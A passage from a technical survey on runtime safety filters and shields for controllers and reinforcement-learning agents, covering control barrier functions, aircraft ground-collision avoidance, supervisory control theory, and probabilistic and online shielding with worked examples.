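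With this method, the backup controller need not be verified either. If a neural network proposes the escape routes and fails to find a new one, the system can still follow the last route that passed the check. The safety argument then depends on the simulation, whose errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. If the disturbances have known limits, the monitor can compute all the states the system might reach instead of a single path.

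Other designers find the recoverable states in advance with a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves that a system starting on one side of a boundary will never cross it. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues apply this method to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking at the last moment is safe but rough. A *control barrier function* makes the intervention gradual by limiting how fast the system may approach the boundary of the safe set. The designer chooses a function h that is at least 0 in the safe set and negative outside it, and requires at every moment that

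dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h is large, so it is allowed to fall quickly. At the boundary, h is 0 and is not allowed to fall.

For the car, let s be the distance from the edge and u the acceleration. A suitable function is h = 2bs − v², which is 0 exactly where full braking would just stop the car in time. While the car is moving forward, h changes at the rate −2v(b + u). With α(h) = γh for some positive number γ, the condition becomes

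u ≤ γh / 2v − b

At 30 metres per second, for a car that can accelerate at no more than 3 metres per second squared, the highest accelerations this allows are:

| Distance from the edge | γ = 1 per second | γ = 4 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 75 m | 0 | no limit |
| 60 m | −5 | no limit |
| 52.5 m | −7.5 | 0 |
| 48 m | −9 | −6 |
| 45 m | −10 | −10 |

The filter brakes later and harder as γ increases. In both columns, the car can always brake as hard as the filter requires, because that is never more than full braking.

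A vehicle usually has several controls, such as steering and brakes, and many combinations may satisfy the condition. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem in each control cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The primary controller proposes u_des, and the filter chooses the permitted u closest to it. In many vehicles and robots, the controls enter the equations of motion linearly, which makes the condition linear in u. The filter then only has to solve a *quadratic program*, a standard problem for which fast methods exist.

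This filter changes the proposal as little as the chosen h and α allow. With γ = 1, it brakes at half strength 60 metres from the edge, where the least-restrictive filter would still let the car accelerate. Alshiekh and colleagues required their shield to intervene as rarely as possible, whereas this filter intervenes more often so that each intervention can be milder.

The difficult part is finding h. For the car, the distance s alone does not work, because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the condition would put no limit on u. According to Hsu and colleagues, existing methods for constructing barrier functions work only for restricted kinds of system and scale badly. The value function V can serve as h where it is smooth enough, but this requires computing V.

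### One structure for all safety filters

Hsu and colleagues wrote their review because researchers in neighbouring fields were reinventing one another's methods under different names. They argue that every safety filter has three parts: a *fallback policy* that could keep the system safe, a *monitor* that evaluates the proposed action, and an *intervention scheme* that changes the action if necessary.

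The monitor may approve an action only if the fallback policy could keep the system safe afterwards, whatever the disturbances. The intervention scheme must produce an approved action whenever the monitor would approve the fallback's action. The theorem states that if the monitor approves the fallback's action in the initial state, the filtered system stays safe under every primary controller. The filter must keep the fallback policy available but might never use it.

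| Filter | Fallback policy | What the monitor checks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-restrictive | best safety policy | worst next value of V is at least 0 | switch to the fallback |
| Control barrier function | action that raises h fastest | h and its rate of change | nearest permitted action |
| Simulation with disturbances | any given backup policy | all possible paths avoid failure and end in a safe set | switch to the fallback |
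| Robot in an unmapped building | braking | robot can stop within the space it has seen | brake |

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. It shows designers which parts they can exchange, so that they can, for instance, combine a value function with the gradual intervention of a barrier function, but it doesn't make it easier to find a good fallback or an accurate monitor.

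The review uses "shielding" for *model predictive shielding*, one of the methods that simulate a backup manoeuvre, and does not discuss the shields of Bloem or Alshiekh and their colleagues. The three parts still fit a post-posed shield well. The fallback is a strategy that wins the safety game, the monitor checks whether an action leads into the winning region, and the intervention replaces the action if it doesn't.

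### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 pilot in 2016 simulates a backup manoeuvre. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, it combines satellite positioning with a digital terrain database and starts a recovery at the last instant. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path intersects the buffered terrain, the system begins the recovery, during which it pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

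The designers ranked three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off.

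"Do not interfere" therefore needed a measurable definition. For a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than this counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted, but it must still start early enough to avoid the ground.

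Before the system entered service, Air Force and NASA teams completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The retrofit of F-16s began in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its *Auto GCAS* page, also undated. The system reached the F-35 in 2019.

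These saves are good evidence that the method works on real aircraft. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force laboratory, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an aircraft into the ground, so the system addresses the main cause of these deaths. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. But both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and counting saves doesn't show how often it failed or intervened unnecessarily.

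Adding a second backup controller can bring back the problem of conflicting supervisors, because a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft might lead into a hillside. The Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System handles both dangers together and rules out escapes that would hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues note that such integration gives better manoeuvres but costs more. Separate systems are easier to verify individually, but a component that chooses between them must resolve their conflicts.

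### From pilots to learned controllers

A fighter pilot is an unverified primary controller, but not a machine-learned one. Hsu and colleagues include two earlier examples of learning on robots. In one, a quadrotor learns to hover in wind while a fallback policy derived from a value function protects it. In the other, a learned safety policy keeps a four-legged robot from falling when a person kicks it. Neural networks can supply safety policies for systems too complex for grid-based computation, but without a guarantee of safety. Hsu and colleagues suggest treating the escape manoeuvres from such a policy as untrusted proposals and checking them by simulation at run time.

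Recent work also looks at how an intervention affects the primary controller. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for racing drivers that made driving safer than it was without assistance. The filter also intervened more smoothly than a least-restrictive filter and left drivers more in control, so the filter that intervenes least often is not always the least intrusive.

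Avoiding a collision may also leave a vehicle unable to finish its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most vehicle filters check only for local dangers such as collisions and road boundaries. Its method checks whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable, given the remaining checkpoints and budget. Supervisory control addresses the same concern through its nonblocking requirement.

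According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter in operation needs more than a correct optimisation. It also needs recent state estimates with justified error limits, a feasible corrective action, and a fallback in case the optimisation fails. Recent estimates matter because, for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a position measured a tenth of a second ago is already wrong by three metres.

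### The ancestry that control engineers claim

Sha relates the sorting example to *recovery blocks*, an older method in fault-tolerant software that checks a result before using it. Hobbs and colleagues trace barrier functions to the verification of nonlinear systems and to Nagumo's theorem, which gives conditions for a system to stay inside a set. They compare backup control to any sensible "Plan B", and their oldest example is Ariadne's thread in Greek myth. They say engineers in many fields have invented the approach independently, and they count reinforcement learning shields as one form of it.

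Hsu and colleagues give a more mathematical ancestry that includes Isaacs's pursuit games, viability theory, and control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can stabilise a system. Their review lists "supervisory control" as a keyword but does not cite Ramadge and Wonham's theory of that name. It does cite a 2023 paper on barrier functions that Ramadge wrote with Hsu, Fisac and another colleague.

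## Are supervisors and shields the same thing, and did one lead to the other?

Engineers compute a factory's supervisor and a water tank's shield in much the same way, by deleting states until nothing can force the system out of the remaining ones. This resemblance raises the questions of whether supervisors and shields are the same kind of mathematical object and whether the inventors of shields took the idea from supervisory control. The answers may differ, because people can arrive at the same equations independently.

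### The water tank as a plant

The hot-water tank becomes a plant in Ramadge and Wonham's sense if each second consists of two events. A valve event, *open* or *close*, sets the valve for that second. A level event then changes the water level by 0, +1 or +2 litres if the valve is open, and by 0 or −1 litres if it is closed. Valve events are controllable because the supervisor can prevent them, while level events are uncontrollable because they depend on how much hot water people use. As before, the level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds.

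The designer also has to mark some states, and the useful choice here is every state that directly follows a valve event. A supervisor that disabled both valve events would leave the plant with no path to a marked state, which the nonblocking requirement rules out.

The algorithm first deletes every state in which the tank is empty or overflowing. In each later round, it deletes a valve setting at a given level if a level event could then lead to a deleted state. It also deletes any state in which the valve must keep a setting that is no longer available.

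| Round | Open setting deleted at | Closed setting deleted at | Applies if the valve must then hold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98–99 litres | 1 litre | any time, or none |
| 2 | 96–97 litres | 2 litres | at least one more second |
| 3 | 94–95 litres | 3 litres | two more seconds |

A valve that has just changed must hold for two more seconds after the current one, so all three rows apply to it. The supervisor therefore never opens a closed valve at 94 litres or more, and never closes an open one at 3 litres or less. A fourth round deletes nothing, because a valve that is free to change can stay as it is at these levels or switch if it has to. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed by solving a game has the same two thresholds.

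Any finite safety game translates in the same way. The environment's moves become uncontrollable events, the system's moves become controllable ones, and the designer marks the states in which the environment moves next. The algorithm deletes exactly the states outside the winning region, and the supervisor enables exactly the actions that keep the game inside it. A preemptive shield gives its agent the same list of actions. When the model is finite and every event is observable, a preemptive shield is therefore a maximally permissive, nonblocking supervisor.

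The learning agent is part of the plant in this translation. Supervisory control does not model how the plant picks one of the enabled events, and in a shielded system the agent makes that choice.

### Turning supervisory control into a game

Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, proved that the basic supervisory control problem can be converted into a reactive synthesis problem. The team came from both fields. Stéphane Lafortune had co-written a textbook on discrete-event systems, and Moshe Vardi had published on reactive synthesis since the 1990s.

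Their result holds under these conditions:

- Finite deterministic automata describe the plant and the specification.
- A single supervisor observes every event.
- The specification K is a set of finite strings that complete a task, and it satisfies K̄ ∩ L_m = K, the equation from Ramadge and Wonham's second theorem.
- The supervisor must be nonblocking and maximally permissive.

The conversion has four steps:

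1. Combine the plant with the automaton for the specification, and mark a combined state only if both parts are marked. A string that has left K̄ can never reach a marked state again, so any nonblocking supervisor for the combined plant also obeys the specification.
2. Let the supervisor's decision depend only on the current state. This loses nothing, because the combined state now contains everything about the past that matters.
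3. Split each step into two moves. In a plant state x, the system first selects from a list of options. The list has one option (x, c) for each controllable event c that can occur in x, and an extra option (x, ⊥) for "no controllable event". The environment then moves. From (x, c) it may choose c or any uncontrollable event that can occur in x. From (x, ⊥) it may choose only an uncontrollable event, and if there is none, the game returns to x.
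4. Look for the most permissive strategy that satisfies the formula AG EF acc, where acc is true in marked states.

The formula belongs to a *branching* temporal logic, which adds A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". It expresses the nonblocking requirement that, from every point the system can reach, some path leads to a marked state.

In the example of the machine with the states idle, working and down, idle is marked, and the supervisor can prevent starts and repairs but not finishes or breakdowns. In the idle state, the system can select (idle, start), (idle, ⊥) or both. If it selects only (idle, ⊥), the game returns to idle forever, which satisfies the formula because idle is marked, but the factory produces nothing. Requiring the most permissive strategy rules out this solution. In the down state, selecting only (down, ⊥) violates the formula because the machine is never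 repaired and so never returns to idle.

Linear temporal logic, which Alshiekh and colleagues use for their specifications, cannot express the nonblocking requirement. A linear formula applies to each execution separately. Removing executions from a system therefore cannot make it violate a formula it satisfies, but it can make a nonblocking plant blocking. In the maze, for example, closing the cat's only way home removes some of its possible walks and leaves it stranded.

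Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any strategy enforces AG EF acc, there is exactly one most permissive strategy, and it depends only on the current state. The result is sound, but the published proof leaves out a step. Its procedure searches for states with no path to a marked state only once, in the unrestricted plant. Suppose a robot in a hall can wait or take a lift, and the lift may either bring it to its goal or get stuck for good. The procedure removes the lift but keeps the hall, where the robot can now only wait. Ramadge and Wonham's algorithm repeats the search after each removal, so it removes the hall too.

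The conversion covers only one family of formulas. For an arbitrary temporal formula, Ehlers and colleagues did not know how to determine whether a most permissive strategy exists and, if it does, compute it. They say their work does not quite connect the two fields, because supervisory control aims to block only undesirable behavior, while reactive synthesis aims to make the system do something.

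Anne-Kathrin Schmuck, Thomas Moor and Rupak Majumdar extended the comparison to processes that never terminate. They described both problems in terms of infinite sequences, using a branch of supervisory control designed for such sequences. They also identified the conditions under which an algorithm from one field can solve the other's problem.

### The same problems in two programs

*Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (Ramezani, Krook and colleagues, 2019) compares the two approaches from the user's perspective. It models two problems in both TuLiP, a program for reactive synthesis, and Supremica, which computes supervisors.

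One problem is to find a winning strategy for the player who starts a game with seven sticks. Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks, and whoever takes the last stick loses.

The TuLiP model has variables for the number of sticks left, whose turn it is, and how many sticks each player takes. Its winning condition is a safety rule that the first player must never take all the remaining sticks. In the Supremica model, the first player's move is a controllable event and the second player's is an uncontrollable one. Its winning condition is a marked state with no sticks left and the first player to move, which means the second player has just taken the last one.

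Working backwards gives the solution. A player facing one stick loses. Leaving the opponent two, three or four sticks is therefore a mistake, since the opponent can reduce any of these to one. A player facing five sticks can leave only two, three or four, so facing five also loses. Leaving six is a mistake too, since the opponent can reduce six to five. From seven sticks, taking one leaves six and taking three leaves four, so the first player has to take two, which leaves five. Whatever the opponent then takes, the first player can leave a single stick.

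Both programs found this strategy. Their agreement is little evidence about the general case, because the game has only one winning strategy and any two correct programs would find it. Ramezani and colleagues note that when a game has several winning strategies, supervisory control tools generally return all of them, while reactive synthesis tools return one.

The game also shows that nonblocking is enough to guarantee success when every run must end. Supremica only ensures that a win remains possible, but every game ends within seven moves, and a nonblocking game can end only in a marked state, so the first player always wins. This argument fails for a plant that can run for ever.

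The other problem involves two cars on a circular two-lane road. The controlled car must stay a safe distance from the other car when they are in the same lane. If the other car could do anything, the controlled car could not avoid collisions while driving. Ramezani and colleagues therefore assume that the other car also keeps its distance and signals before it changes lanes. They also require the controlled car to drive at some point, since their safety rules alone don't ensure it ever moves.

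The two theories and shields handle such assumptions differently. TuLiP uses a formula of the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". If the environment departs from the abstraction, a shield's game moves to a "paradise" state, where the system wins. In supervisory control, the plant's language omits the events that the designer considers impossible. All three lose their guarantees if the assumptions are wrong.

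### Where supervisors and shields differ

A supervisor may disable every controllable event and wait. This is often reasonable in a factory, where an idle machine does no harm. Ehlers and colleagues define a strategy in reactive synthesis as having at least one move at every step, which is why their conversion needs the extra option ⊥. A shield must also leave the agent at least one action. The tank's valve is always either open or closed, so a supervisor that disabled both settings would require something impossible. The choice of marked states prevented this in the tank example. If the designer had marked every state, a supervisor could have stopped the plant at any point and still counted as nonblocking.

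If safety were the only requirement, computing a supervisor would be easy. Ehlers and colleagues observe that it would be enough to check the supervisor that disables everything it can. If that supervisor doesn't keep the plant safe, no other will, because every other supervisor allows at least as much. This check doesn't work for a shield, because even the most cautious shield must choose among actions, and the safe choice may depend on the state. For example, the valve has to open when the water level is low and close when it is high.

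Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can forbid things but cannot make them happen. A post-posed shield goes further by replacing the agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. It can be built by using supervisory control to produce a maximally permissive supervisor, which determines which actions are safe, and then adding a rule to choose the replacement, since supervisory control does not provide one.

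The 2015 shield of Bloem and colleagues is further from a supervisor. It can be described as one by treating the controller's outputs as uncontrollable events and the shield's outputs as controllable ones, but a maximally permissive supervisor would allow the shield every legal output. In the traffic light example, it would let the shield show red to both roads even when the controller had correctly given the highway green. The designer therefore has to add minimum interference as a separate requirement, so that the shield uses the legal output closest to the controller's.

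Ehlers and colleagues model a coffee machine in both styles to show the difference between leaving a choice open and making it. In the supervisory version, one recipe uses one grinding step and two brewing steps, and a stronger one uses two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor enables both grinding and brewing, so the machine can follow either recipe. It then disables any step that would depart from the recipe the machine has begun.

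In the reactive version, the controller has to switch the grinder and the brewer on or off at every time step. The first specification requires two steps of grinding after the button is pressed, followed by three steps of brewing without grinding. No controller can meet it, because if someone presses the button at steps one and two, the controller must grind at step three for the second press but must not grind then for the first. The supervisory version avoids this problem because its plant ignores the button while busy. Ehlers and colleagues repair the specification by letting the controller delay the next cup, or by assuming that nobody presses the button while the machine is running.

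Liveness requirements cause a deeper difference, because a most permissive solution may not exist. In one of their examples, a system can move back and forth between states 1 and 2, or go from either to state 3, which it must eventually reach. One strategy allows no moves between 1 and 2, another allows at most one, another at most two, and so on. Each is more permissive than the one before and still ensures that the system reaches state 3. No strategy is the most permissive, because one that allowed every finite number of moves would also have to allow moving back and forth forever, and the system might then never reach state 3.

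Replacing "eventually" with AG EF removes the problem. A system that moves between states 1 and 2 forever can always reach state 3, so the strategy that forbids nothing is acceptable. Supervisory control can guarantee a single best answer partly because it requires only that success remain possible. Shields for safety properties also have a single largest list of allowed actions, but a shield that had to guarantee progress would have the same problem as the system in this example.

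### Descent or parallel discovery

The papers that introduced shields name ancestors other than supervisory control. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues discussed Schneider's halting monitors, the edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues, and the buffering monitors of Falcone and colleagues as earlier work on enforcement. They connected their algorithm to Church's synthesis problem and to research on robust synthesis, which tries to satisfy as much of a specification as possible when its assumptions fail. The 2017 preprint by Alshiekh and colleagues lists 24 references, none of them to work by Ramadge or Wonham.

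The dates are also consistent with a separate origin. Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969, 13 years before Ramadge and Wonham's first outline, so researchers in reactive synthesis did not need supervisory control to learn how to compute a strategy against an uncooperative environment. The design of the 2015 shield suggests this too, because it has no plant model and no maximally permissive solution, both of which one would expect in a method derived from supervisory control. Its most distinctive feature, a limit on how long the shield may deviate from the controller, has no counterpart in Ramadge and Wonham's basic theory.

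Two groups in this field had already arrived at similar ideas independently. Wonham's group came across Arnold and Nivat's 1980 work only in 1992. Wonham and colleagues explain that the two communities were rather isolated at the time, and they thank Arnold for helping to clarify the connection in retrospect.

By the time shields appeared, this isolation had ended. Thistle and Wonham had published on temporal logic in control as early as 1986, and computer scientists began to study supervisory control in the 1990s. Howard Wong-Toi, for instance, wrote about reactive synthesis with David Dill in 1991 and about supervisory control with Gérard Hoffmann in 1992. In 1993 he contributed to what Wonham and colleagues believe was the first use of symbolic computation in supervisory control. Arnold returned to the subject in 2003 with a paper that Ehlers and colleagues list among computer scientists'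 contributions to it.

The 2017 shield preprint cites a paper by Thomas Henzinger and Peter Kopke on controlling systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour. Ehlers and colleagues list a 1997 paper by the same pair among computer scientists' studies of supervisory control. An idea from Ramadge and Wonham could have reached the shield papers through work like this without anyone citing the original.

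The most direct personal link is Rüdiger Ehlers, who helped write both the comparison of the two fields and the 2017 preprint. The comparison appeared online in March 2016, so at least one inventor of shields for learning agents knew supervisory control well. The preprint cites neither the comparison nor supervisory control theory. Ehlers and his co-authors may have thought the theory irrelevant to their method, or may have chosen references that machine learning readers would recognise. The references may therefore leave out work they had learned from.

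If supervisory control influenced the 2017 shield, it was most likely in the abstraction. The 2015 shield had no abstraction, and Ehlers and colleagues had just written at length about adding a plant to reactive synthesis. But the preprint also cites work on using reactive synthesis with abstractions to control physical systems, including a paper by Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Ufuk Topcu and Richard Murray. Topcu also co-wrote the preprint. The abstraction could have come from either line of work, or from both.

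Könighofer and colleagues use supervisory control in their 2025 overview to interpret shields, not to explain their origin, so the overview doesn't settle whether one led to the other. The documented ancestors of shields are therefore runtime enforcement and reactive synthesis. It is plausible that supervisory control indirectly influenced the 2017 shield, but there is much less reason to suspect this of the 2015 shield.

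Testimony from the people who wrote the shield papers would be the best evidence, as it was for Arnold and Wonham. Early drafts, lecture slides or reviewers' reports could show whether anyone mentioned supervisory control while the papers were being written. Historians could also trace the references for the safety-game algorithm to see whether they lead to Ramadge and Wonham or only to Church's problem. A draft that used the controllability condition or the supremal controllable sublanguage would be much stronger evidence than one that used the backward deletion of states, because those two ideas are distinctive to supervisory control theory. The backward deletion of states can't settle the question, since both traditions had it.

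## How much must the enforcer know about its environment?

A factory supervisor or a water-tank shield can look ahead only because someone has given it a model. Schneider's monitor works without one, so people can run an unfamiliar program under it without first understanding the program. This difference matters more in reinforcement learning. Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they have no good model of the environment, but a shield seems to require one.

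The disagreement comes partly from what each enforcer can do at the last moment. A monitor that can halt a program has a safe action in every state, so it can wait until the program is about to take a forbidden step. A car 40 metres from the cliff can no longer avoid going over. An enforcer needs a model when some states offer no safe action, because it has to recognise those states before the system enters them. Basin and colleagues had to add a small model to the security theory for the same reason, since no monitor can prevent time from passing.

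Even then the model can be rough, because the shield needs only limits on what could happen next. Engineers can often state such limits for an environment they cannot predict. They may still get the limits wrong, or the limits may be so wide that the shield blocks almost everything.

### What a conservative abstraction guarantees

The abstraction in the 2017 shield may allow more than the real environment can do, so the designer can set wide limits on its behaviour where the facts are uncertain, though this restricts the agent more. In the tank example, the inflow is at most 2 litres a second, and the shield lets the valve open at levels up to 93 litres. If the designer suspects that the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve may add 9 litres before it can close, and the highest permitted level drops to 90. That is a small loss, but if the limits are too wide, no shield exists,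 as in the case of a very weak inflow.

An abstraction that is too narrow does more harm. Suppose the designer assumes a maximum of 2 litres a second, but the true maximum is 3. The shield lets the valve open at 93 litres, and a second later the level is 96, which the abstraction rules out. The game then moves to the "paradise" state, where the system has won. Every action there counts as safe, so the shield stops blocking anything, even though the environment is more dangerous than the designer assumed.

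Alshiekh and colleagues chose this rule because the system has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, and they note that such an observation proves the abstraction wrong. An engineer could use the observation to trigger an alarm or a backup controller. Restarting the game from the observed level would not help here, because the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. That is safe only up to 95 litres, and the tank may reach 102.

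Some errors also stay hidden for a long time. If the inflow reaches 3 litres a second only when the neighbours are away, the shield may run for months before any observation contradicts the abstraction.

### Blocking actions by their risk

A conservative abstraction treats a one-in-a-million accident like a likely one. In a warehouse where other forklifts might turn anywhere, nearly every move could end in a collision, and a shield that accepted no risk would keep its own forklift parked. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replace the worst case with probabilities:

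1. Observe the other agents on small maps, and count how often each takes each path when the shielded agent is, for example, near or far, north or south. Turn the counts into probabilities.
2. Combine these probabilities with the real map into a Markov decision process that leaves out the rewards.
3. For each action a, compute val(a), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after a. This assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.
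4. Let optval be the smallest of these values in the current state, and allow a if δ · val(a) ≤ optval.

The designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the smallest risk among the available actions. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

Suppose a forklift can turn left, go straight on or turn right. The table compares the rule, with δ at 0.5, with a fixed limit of 5 per cent:

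| Crossing | Risk: left | Risk: straight | Risk: right | Allowed with δ = 0.5 | Allowed under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 2% | 3% | 20% | left, straight | left, straight |
| Crowded | 40% | 50% | 80% | all three | none |
| Clear on the left | 0% | 0.1% | 20% | left | left, straight |

The relative rule always leaves at least one action, since the safest one passes by definition. But at the crowded crossing it allows an 80 per cent risk, because the safest choice already carries a 40 per cent risk. When the left is clear, it forbids a risk of one in a thousand, and no positive δ would change that. The fixed limit is more sensible at the clear crossing but leaves the forklift with no allowed action at the crowded one. In the extended version of their work on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues fall back on the safest action when no action meets the limit.

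A strict shield can also keep the forklift away from the busy exit where it has to deliver its packages. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering δ a little whenever the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards. At the quiet crossing, lowering δ to 0.1 would permit the right turn, since 0.1 × 20% is exactly 2%. The shield stores the risks in a table, so changing δ doesn't require recomputing them.

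The risks are calculated over only a limited number of steps, because over unlimited time the probability of an accident is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the learned probabilities add up. Jansen and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots and avoids ghosts. Leaving out the dots, which affect only the score, reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The program then analysed small parts of the model separately, which took almost six hours on a single processor core for the largest maze.

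In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its scores. Several ghosts can take more than ten steps to surround the player, and by the time the shield detects the danger, every move is risky.

In the warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 per cent, and shielding more crossings had little further effect.

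### When a perfect model is not enough

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show this with an agent that meets two optional gambles in a row, each with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and then an unavoidable gamble with the same risk. The agent's total risk is 10 per cent if it declines both optional gambles, 19 per cent if it takes one, and 27.1 per cent if it takes both. At each optional gamble, a shield with δ = 0.5 compares the 19 per cent risk of accepting with the 10 per cent risk of declining, and allows the agent to accept. If the designer's limit is 20 per cent, the agent can exceed it by taking both.

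A shield that kept a record of the first gamble could block the next, but memory does not solve the general problem. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into room A or room B, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the designer accepts a total risk of 50 per cent. The agent meets this limit if it would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms, but not if it would do so in both.

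Now the agent is in room A and chooses the fatal action. If the shield allows fatal actions in both rooms, the total risk can reach 100 per cent. If it blocks them in either room, it interferes with an agent that would have acted harmlessly in the other room and so stayed within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with compliant agents. The conflict disappears at a limit of 0, which is why the tank's shield could do both.

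The shield in this example has perfect information about its environment, but not about what the agent would have done in the room it never entered. Heck and colleagues offer several ways to proceed without that information. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room. It keeps the guarantee, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a shield that accepts no avoidable risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is much weaker.

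The designer can also decide in advance to tolerate the fatal action in room A but never in room B. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of the agent's past choices, adding a choice only if the worst behaviour the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The shield can also be updated during operation, but it must block a new choice the first time and can allow it from the next episode at the earliest. They prove that updating the shield after every step could allow an unsafe policy.

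### Computing risk while the system runs

Online shielding avoids most of the almost six hours of preparation for the maze by analysing only the decision the agent is about to face. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that builds a small model each time the agent enters a corridor. The model covers the time until the next crossing and then a fixed number of further turns for every agent. The program computes the risk of each exit and applies the same relative rule. If another agent commits to a path in the meantime, the program can repeat the calculation without that uncertainty.

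They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, timing 200 computations for each setting:

| Steps ahead | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 second | under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second | about 3 seconds |
| nearly 30 | over 10 seconds | minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the number of steps. It hardly changed when the snakes grew from 10 to 15 squares, although longer snakes can lie on the map in far more ways. With a shield that looked 15 steps ahead, the agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, while an agent that had trained and played without a shield won 54.

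Könighofer and colleagues compare their times with the six-hour computation for PAC-MAN. The games differ, and the PAC-MAN computation covered every situation in advance, so the comparison shows how much work online shielding avoids, not how fast it is at the same task. Online shielding lets engineers use a map that has recently changed, but it still requires a model of how the other snake behaves. A wrong model would distort the risks just as it would in a table computed in advance.

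### Shields for continuous motion

Many machines are *hybrid systems*, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes. The main example in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) is a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The player gets ten chances a second to hit the ball, but a hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce takes away between 3 and 15 per cent of the ball's speed, and the player loses if the ball comes to rest.

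To compute a shield, Brorholt and colleagues divide the ball's possible heights and speeds into small rectangular cells. One cell leads to another under an action if some state in the first can reach some state in the second within a tenth of a second. They then solve a finite safety game in which the player chooses an action and an opponent chooses any cell that action can lead to. The game is a conservative abstraction because it includes every move the ball can make, and they prove that a strategy that is safe in the game is safe for the real ball.

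The proof assumes exact knowledge of which cells lead to which. For some nonlinear systems, no algorithm can determine this. Brorholt and colleagues approximate it by taking a few evenly spaced points in each cell, simulating each for a tenth of a second, and recording where they land. If no sample lands in a cell, the program treats that cell as unreachable, even though a state between the samples might reach it. The sampled game can therefore leave out real moves, whereas a conservative abstraction must include them all. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover shields built this way.

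They tested these shields instead, with an agent that acted at random for a million episodes, because a trained agent might rarely have challenged the shield. For comparison, they computed the moves with a program that overestimates what the ball can reach:

| Method | Cells | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 samples per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | unsafe run found |
| 4 samples per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | no violation |
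| 4 samples per dimension | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | no violation |
| Overestimate, coarser time steps | 3.6 million | 24.5 hours | no shield for the starting state |
| Overestimate, finer time steps | 3.6 million | 41 hours | safe by construction |

Sampling is more than a hundred times faster, but the evidence is weaker. After a million episodes without a violation, we can be 99 per cent confident that the ball fails in at most about five episodes per million. Each episode lasts two minutes, so this upper bound is roughly one failure in 7,000 hours, whereas aviation's limit is one in a billion hours. The true rate may be far below the upper bound, but the test cannot show that.

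Results for an industrial voltage converter give another reason for caution, because a shield passed a million test episodes although its model was incomplete. The program had produced that shield using two samples per dimension. With three samples and the same cells, it concluded that no shield existed for the starting state, because the extra samples revealed moves that the first model had left out. Smaller cells solved the problem.

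### Learning the model or checking it in operation

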